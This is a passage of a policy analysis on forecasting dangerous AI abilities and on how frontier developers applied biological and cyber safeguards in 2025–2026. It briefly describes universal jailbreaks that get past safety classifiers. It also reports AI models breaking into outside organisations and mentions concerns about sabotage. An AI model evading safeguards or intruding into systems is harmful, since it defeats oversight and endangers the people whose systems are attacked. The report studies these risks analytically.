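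Berti and colleagues add that partial credit can be misleading. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They describe several later experiments in which jumps persisted under smoother scoring. Theory also gives a reason to expect a jump in one kind of task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) argues that a model cannot solve a certain retrieval problem unless it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that every jump comes from the scoring method, though the problem is artificial.

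A 2026 experiment described by Berti and colleagues may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao and other researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the models split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size.

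If large models behave in the same way, a developer could forecast the probability that its next model will have an ability, but not whether it will. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it sees only one result. Berti and colleagues describe another study, of more than 5,000 entries on public leaderboards, that found no sharp jumps on any of 12 tests. That may be because a survey of thousands of models would average over many such results.

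The evidence suggests that crude scoring and a shortage of models cause many apparent jumps in ability. Four tasks from Wei's list, for example, followed smooth curves once Ruan and colleagues had enough models to plot. Testers therefore have good reason to use partial credit and large tests. But the evidence also suggests that some jumps are real, so testers can't assume that these methods will reveal every ability in advance.

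### How smooth progress can become a sudden danger

Even if Schaeffer and his co-authors are right about the cause of the jumps, all-or-nothing scoring may be the right way to measure danger, because completing most of the steps doesn't help an attacker if the weapon doesn't work.

A longer version of the earlier ten-step task has 20 steps and again allows no mistakes. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. The table assumes steady progress, with the model's error rate per step halving every six months.

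| Month | Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 6 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 90% | 12% |
| 18 | 95% | 36% |
| 24 | 97.5% | 60% |

Tracking the individual steps gives an earlier warning, but small errors in measuring them become large errors in the forecast. If the true reliability per step is between 93% and 97%, the chance of completing a 20-step project is between 23% and 54%. At 95% per step, doubling the project to 40 steps cuts the success rate from 36% to 13%. Models that can notice and correct their mistakes will do better than these figures.

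Danger can also increase suddenly when a model gains the last skill it needs for a project. If a project requires five skills and a model has four, even modest progress in the fifth could make the project possible, while further progress in the other four makes little difference. Long gaps between releases add to the effect. In the table, a company that released models only at months 6 and 18 would go from 1.2% to 36% in a single release.

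### What experts expected

Experts can account for factors that no curve includes, such as practical obstacles in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities, and when models would reach them.

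The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to do so only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so most forecasts were at least five years too late.

It is doubtful that the risk had by then risen fivefold, as a literal reading of the survey implied, because the experts were picturing a model from the 2030s. They may have assumed that a model able to match top virologists would be just as good at guiding a novice through laboratory work, while o3 had shown only that it could answer the questions. A risk estimate based on one score can be wrong if a model reaches that score without the other abilities the experts expected it to have.

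The institute's next survey found an error in the opposite direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions for Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
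|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Chance could explain part of the internet-only group's error, because a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. Chance can't explain the error for the group with models, because a true rate of 27% would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people.

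Virologists know the work best but made the largest errors, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, though, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one trial.

Experts therefore underestimated how soon models would master written tests and overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Moving every forecast a few years earlier would have fixed the first error but worsened the second. After learning the result, most forecasters expected only about 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

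### Why harm is harder to forecast than a score

A score depends on the model and the test, but harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, what materials they can get, whether anyone stops them and how far the damage spreads.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to cover all these steps, using historical cases, expert judgement and rates of comparable events. It considers a model that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that also has a significant effect in a study of attack operations. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about two million deaths per epidemic (10,000 divided by 0.5%), so the result depends heavily on an estimate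 of severity that no test of a model can supply. Reviewers reached similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

The forecasters in the laboratory survey disagreed even more about harm. The middle half of their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Learning the trial's result lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who took the second survey did not change their estimate.

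Observing whether outbreaks occur may not settle the disagreement for decades, since even ten years without one would be only slightly more likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% than at 1.5%.

A forecast of harm can also change the outcome. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If a warning led governments and companies to take these steps, the harm might never occur, and it would be hard to tell whether the warning had been right.

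The evidence suggests that forecasters can predict average scores on established tests a few months ahead, with errors of around 10 percentage points, as long as weaker models already score above chance. Over a year or so, they can be fairly confident that scores will keep rising, but AISI's estimate of the pace changed by a factor of 1.7 in three months. Dates for reaching a particular level are much less certain, and the interval for RE-Bench spans nearly eight years. Forecasts of how much a model will help novices have been off by a factor of five, and forecasts of catastrophic harm have no useful record of accuracy.

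Forecasters can improve their predictions of test scores because they can check them against a new model within months. If, before training ended, developers published forecasts like the informal ones in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, outsiders could see whether a developer tends to underestimate its models' abilities.

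## What happened when the alarms went off?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that a model had or might have reached a threshold set in the company's policy. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without establishing that their models were dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from its first precautionary measures to its highest threshold in seven months.

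### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the company's weapons threshold to need only its basic protections, the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard. But the model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to release its next top model under the stricter ASL-3 Standard, even if nobody had yet determined that the model needed it.

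Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, had crossed a threshold for helping people with weapons. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed it, are harder to run because they usually require trials with people.

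| Test | Levels set by Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: scores compared with internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
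| Weapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%. Every participant made critical errors.

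The gain of 2.53 times was just within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the gain would have been about 2.9 times, and groups this small can easily differ by three points. The trial could raise suspicion about a model but could not confirm it, because the upper level was a gain of five times and, with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have meant a gain of only four. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means 80 percentage points.

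After three days of testing Opus 4, Deloitte's specialists reported substantially greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed differently in kind from any they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

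Sonnet 4 also scored between the two levels on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. The company released it under ASL-2 because people gained less from it in the planning trial and Deloitte found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. That decision is defensible, but an outsider who knew only the score ranges could not have predicted it.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards and might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The safeguards were still in place more than a year later.

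### What the new safeguards did

Anthropic mainly added classifiers, which are separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first, they covered only biological weapons.

The design relies on attackers needing a lot of help. Anthropic expected them to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. If someone needs 50 dangerous answers and each attempt independently has a 99% chance of being blocked by the classifiers, each answer would take about 100 attempts on average, or 5,000 in total. Nearly all of these attempts would leave a record that could expose the user.

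A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it reliably gets past a model's safeguards, so the same way of prompting might work for all 50 questions. Anthropic therefore concentrated on them. It paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, had security firms look for them on public forums and black markets, and planned to retrain its classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Early testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it found ways to fix. Organisations with legitimate needs could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

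Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state groups. One control requires two people to authorise access. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are so large, copying them at that speed would take a long time, and staff could notice the unusual traffic and block it.

The evidence behind these measures was narrower than the threshold's name suggests. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on the British and American AI institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological ones. The agency shares only general results with Anthropic, to protect secret information.

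### OpenAI's warnings about biology

OpenAI warned the public months before it changed a model's classification. In February 2025, *Deep research*, its safety report on a web research tool, rated the underlying model Medium for chemical and biological risk. But several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, the company's threshold for a High rating. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold in the near future.

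OpenAI repeated the forecast on June 18 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) and said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already put early versions of these safeguards on models below the threshold, including o3, and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. He thought even 99% accuracy would not be enough, according to Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (2025).

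OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17. The model can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, and it was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the accompanying system card, were mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
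|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though above the average human score of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Best of OpenAI's models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical know-how | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten questions that require a thorough search of the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

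The last result exaggerates the general difference between the models, because SecureBio, which ran the test, chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. On two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent did worse than o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after only a few seconds.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that rarely refused. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced people would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of its errors could set back even a partly trained user by months.

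OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards anyway, because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together put a model over it. This is a good reason for caution. If each model scores three points higher than the last, and a test cannot reliably detect a difference of less than five, every new model will look about as safe as the one before, even though the total gain after five releases is 15 points. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats the precautionary wording.

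The safeguards included training the model to withhold detailed instructions, monitoring that could block an answer, and human review that could lead OpenAI to suspend an account or notify the police. The High threshold concerns novices, but experts consulted by OpenAI had warned that the model might help other experts make and modify known biological threats, so the company added protections against that too.

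Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. SecureBio's virologists found that users could combine background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single interaction more effectively than with earlier models, which weakens this assumption. If an attacker needs fewer conversations, developers have fewer chances to spot a pattern through monitoring.

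### Google's alerts

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on August 1, 2025, two weeks after OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The safety review found that it might have reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. The critical level above that threshold covers models that could significantly help attackers with few resources.

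Gemini 3 Pro, which Google covered in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), later reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Because of that alert, Google ran additional tests on the model's successor three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), in a passage reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that the new model was better at hacking and again reached the alert threshold, but did not provide enough uplift to reach the critical level. Google kept its cybersecurity safeguards in place.

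This is the closest any of the three companies came to the safety buffer described earlier. After the alarm went off, the next model improved but was still some distance from the critical level. Because Google published no figure for that distance, outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had used up a tenth of the buffer or nearly all of it. Google does not always wait for a model to reach a critical level before acting. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes safeguards before that point as part of normal development.

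### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either.

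Slower tests had not resolved the question. Anthropic supported the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, but its results were inconclusive and came out after more powerful models were available.

A company can respond to ambiguity by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did. Suppose it puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. Under the decision rule given earlier, a precaution is worthwhile if missing a real danger would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Classifiers that add moderate computing costs and occasionally block a biologist's legitimate question easily meet that condition. The same 10% might not justify a measure a hundred times as burdensome, such as keeping a model off the market for a year.

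Ambiguous evidence also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments that they needed safeguards too. But a government asked to restrict an entire industry will want stronger evidence than a company needs to act on its own. Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action. The alarms therefore changed the company's own behaviour more than they created agreement about the danger.

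### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's 2026 system cards treat the lower of two biological and chemical weapons thresholds as reached, but not the higher one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, defines both. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, a non-novel weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Because Anthropic treats this threshold as reached, it maintains protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4.

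The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model would let this team complete the whole project, from design to use, without one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the standard does not loosen as rival models improve.

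In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. That threshold depends on whether a model can replace a leading specialist, so a model might save such a specialist months of work and still fall below it.

The judgement therefore depends heavily on the definition. In 2025 Anthropic defined the next danger level to include models that substantially helped state programmes with moderate resources, for example by greatly speeding up existing work. A model with the abilities Anthropic attributes to Mythos 5 might have fitted that description. Anthropic had called the earlier definition preliminary, and the new standard of replacing a scarce expert is more precise than "substantial" help. But the change also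 lets a company acknowledge serious uplift and still report that a model is below the threshold.

Evidence about such a rare skill is hard to obtain. Anthropic's policy concedes that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its 2025 tests of Opus 4 against the old danger level illustrate the difficulty:

- A set of creative biology questions had no measured human score to compare with. SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would get about 10%, while Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 41%. Anthropic treated the similarity between the models as weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the danger level.
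- On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the level needed to rule out concern. On the other two, many answers exceeded the lower limit, but the models could find some answers in published work.
- One expert discussed weapons design with the model for two days and found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7.

Two of these three pieces of evidence compare Opus 4 with an older model. Such a comparison is reassuring only if the older model was far from the danger level. It is also vulnerable to the problem OpenAI identified with ChatGPT agent, that many small steps can add up. Anthropic recognised this and did not treat the creative biology test as strong evidence.

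Once a company accepts that a model significantly helps well-resourced attackers, it has to determine whether those attackers still need a leading specialist. Testing this directly would require a realistic trial in which capable teams attempted a harmless project as original as a real attack, some with such a specialist and others with the model. Without such a trial, the answer depends on the opinions of a few experts, which the public has little means of checking.

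### Seven months in cybersecurity

OpenAI's cyber classifications changed much faster than the biological ones. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was still below the High cyber threshold. It did about as well as o3 on hacking puzzles, and no model OpenAI tested could complete either of the two simulated attacks, even with hints. Models succeeded only when testers supplied part of the code.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

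| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, treated as High as a precaution | Released it with the safeguards for High models |
| August 7 | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| September 1 | GPT-6 Astra designated Critical | Limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers |
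| September 3 | No change | Began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests |

OpenAI announced the first step in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) describes the August restrictions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covers the September limits on access. Astra was also one reason for OpenAI's training pauses in August. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

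The announcement that OpenAI could not rule out Critical came 183 days after the precautionary High classification, and the designation followed 25 days later. Less than 14 months before that, OpenAI's best models could not complete a simulated attack on a small online shop.

These steps show that OpenAI was willing to restrict a model and accept a delay. But its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and Astra already existed by August 7. If Astra was Critical by then, the announcement gave OpenAI no lead time. The designation in September confirmed a danger the company was already handling.

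Of these steps, only the February decision could have served as an early warning of the Critical level. It gave about six months' notice, longer than the two or three months Anthropic later spent strengthening its security. But OpenAI had designed the High threshold to mark one level of danger, and published no estimate of how long a High model's successors would take to become Critical. By the August announcement, OpenAI's research models had already broken into Hugging Face.

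### How much warning was there?

| Case | Warning | Decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025, after tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025, ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, biology | February 25, 2025, models "on the cusp" of High | July 17, 2025, ChatGPT agent treated as High | 142 days |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | August 7, 2026, could not rule out Critical | September 1, 2026, GPT-6 Astra designated Critical | 25 days |

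These intervals end with a company's decision rather than the arrival of a dangerous ability, so they are not lead times. In biology, nobody knows when that ability arrived, or whether it had arrived at all when the companies acted. The true lead time could be longer than the table suggests, or negative if an earlier model was already dangerous. OpenAI rated o3 below High even though the model had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

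### Did the system work?

*Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, praises OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence of risk. It presents the decision as a model for other developers. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers and that other companies have adopted similar ones against biological weapons.

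The biology cases support this view well. Both companies began work on safeguards before the model that triggered the alarm was ready, tested parts of them on earlier models, and had protections in place on launch day. Both acted on signs of danger without waiting for proof, and neither had to withhold its model while it built safeguards from scratch. The absence of a known catastrophe since then adds little to this evidence, because such events are rare anyway.

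Critics point out that the developer made every important decision. It chose the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders assessed the remaining risk and advised management, overseen by a board committee. The full report on the safeguards was confidential, partly because it could help attackers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post on the system card, complained that OpenAI had not stated whether its High security controls were in place, and that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The policies were also voluntary in the United States, as another critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, stressed when Opus 4 launched.

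Evidence from Deloitte and SecureBio made Anthropic and OpenAI more cautious, and Anthropic shared its complete assessment, including results it did not publish, with outside testing partners. But none of these outside organisations could require a company to raise a model's classification or delay its release.

A developer that judges its own model has a reason to play down the danger, yet both companies chose the more cautious classification in biology. This counts only somewhat in their favour, because the precaution was a fairly small burden and both could still release their products. OpenAI's pauses over Astra are stronger evidence of caution, since they delayed work on its most valuable models. Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons is harder to assess because it chose the less cautious classification, finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. The opposite finding would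 have required Anthropic to extend its protections to more kinds of use, and outsiders have no published score they could use to check the judgement.

The record in biology therefore supports acting on a forecast before the tests are conclusive. The cyber record is worse. OpenAI responded seriously once it suspected that Astra was Critical, but by then the model might already have been dangerous, and the months when an early warning would have been most useful had passed.

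## How can safeguards be planned for a hazard that does not yet exist?

When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Within three years they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic describes the policy as an attempt to handle risks that did not exist when it was written but could emerge quickly.

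A developer planning that far ahead does not know what form the danger will take, which test would reveal it, or which safeguards would be strong enough. It still has to begin, because strong safeguards take months to build and some depend on unfinished research.

Even the list of dangers is hard to get right. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the categories for radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic gave no explanation and suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, models were advancing towards their thresholds fastest in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy,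 in force since July, still has no row for cyberattacks.

### Leaving the higher levels blank

In 2023 Anthropic described in detail the safeguards for its next danger level, ASL-3. It left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined because it could not say what would protect models several generations away. It hoped to define these levels once it understood those models better.

A detailed plan for ASL-4 would have been mostly guesswork in 2023, and Anthropic's experience with its more precise rules shows the problem. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step, which was a fault in the testing. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. That was a fault in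 the policy, because nobody knew how to predict a buffer with confidence.

A company that leaves part of its plan blank has to fill it in later, when strict safeguards would delay a product that is nearly ready. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by requiring itself to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped the rule in March 2025, two months before it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The same revision added some thresholds beyond ASL-3, so the company was still planning ahead, but without a binding deadline.

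### Agreeing on the response in advance

Policies of this kind rest on if-then commitments, promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) adds a second promise, that the developer will delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

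A conditional promise is attractive because people can agree on a response while the hazard is still hypothetical. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both sign it, since the sceptic believes it will require almost nothing of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hazard has a 20% chance of arriving. Full safeguards cost 100 units, preparing them in advance costs 10, and the harm is 1,000 if the hazard arrives while the safeguards are missing.

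| Approach | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Apply full safeguards now | 100 |
| Wait for harm, then build them | 0.2 × (100 + 1,000) = 220 |
| If-then commitment, always kept | 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 |
| If-then commitment, kept half the time | 10 + 0.2 × (100 + 500) = 130 |

A reliable commitment is by far the cheapest approach. But if k is the chance that the developer both notices the hazard and keeps its word, the expected cost is 30 + 200 × (1 − k). When k is below 65%, this exceeds 100, and it would be better to apply the safeguards immediately, even though they may prove unnecessary. If-then commitments therefore make sense only if the tests work and developers still keep their promises when the condition is met.

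### What makes a good tripwire?

Karnofsky calls the "if" part of the promise a tripwire capability, or tripwire, meaning an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong and possibly expensive safeguards. Developers use the term capability threshold for a similar idea. When he wrote, almost every published tripwire came from a company policy that did not explain the choice. He did not blame the companies for setting tripwires before thorough research had been done, because waiting for it could have taken years.

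He proposed five criteria for choosing tripwires:

- A plausible threat model connects the ability to harm, so that a widely available model with that ability and no special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- Without them, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
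- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The ability might appear fairly soon.

Under the second criterion, conditional promises are for measures that take long preparation, such as making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests however users phrase them, or protecting its weights from a determined thief with help from inside the company. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer has no reason to make it conditional and should apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

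The third criterion excludes many real harms because it counts only the damage that remains after society has reacted. A model that is very good at fraud might cause early losses, but banks would improve their fraud detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses became enormous. A weapon of mass destruction, however, could kill many people the first time someone used it, before anyone could adapt.

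Karnofsky's first tripwire is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. This is the role of a human expert adviser, which makes the threat easier to analyse than an open-ended fear of powerful AI. The adviser works entirely through a computer, so a model could trigger the tripwire without being able to handle materials. His five other tripwires cover help for state weapons programmes, cheaper mass persuasion, stronger state hacking, faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research.

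Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within about a year. For the biological tripwire, a model would guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Passing would not prove that the model was dangerous, but because no harder test would be available, he argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

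A limit eval also helps people design cheaper tests, which can check for skills that a model would need to pass the limit eval.

The 2025 laboratory trial with novices is the closest published study to a biological limit eval, although its tasks were easier than a complete weapons project. Karnofsky had proposed limit evals as a fallback for when easy tests stopped being reassuring. In biology, that happened before anyone had a full limit eval ready to run on each new model.

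### How the conditions moved

The promise for ASL-3 worked largely as intended. Anthropic published a plan for the standard in October 2024, seven months before a model made it necessary. Besides the classifiers, the plan included decoy files posing as model weights, which would expose a thief who accessed them. Anthropic later applied the standard and considered the burden reasonable.

The record looks weaker beside the policy's own revision history. Anthropic changed several conditions or safeguards shortly before they would have become demanding.

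| Revision | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dropped the deadline for defining the next level's tests | Two months before ASL-3 first applied |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | The month in which ASL-3 first applied |
| February 2026 | Removed a threshold for automating the work of one junior AI researcher | Two weeks after Anthropic said the threshold was becoming hard to rule out |

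Each change had a stated reason. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, Anthropic reasonably argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

The third change is harder to defend. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the junior-researcher threshold, but added that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On February 24 the new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one. In its current form, the main test is whether models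 could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or whether AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, but the obligation attached to the old threshold is gone.

Developers naturally revise their rules most often near a threshold, because that is when they learn most about it. They would be foolish to keep a bad rule just because they wrote it early. But the commercial cost of a promise also becomes clear at that point, so we can't tell from the timing alone why a developer revised a rule.

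### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026.

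Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every leading developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops completely, the total falls only to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If its customers then move to the other four and raise each one's risk to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%.

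This argument is strong for misuse, since an attacker whom one company turns away can try another with a similar model. It is much weaker if the company that pauses has a clear lead, because its rivals then have no comparable model. It also leaves out how a pause might affect governments and competitors. Williams and Freund suggest that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted the joint action that Anthropic says is missing.

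Another reason was that, for its highest level of danger, Anthropic would have needed security that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its upper levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

### What the current policy promises

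Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it believes the whole industry should do.

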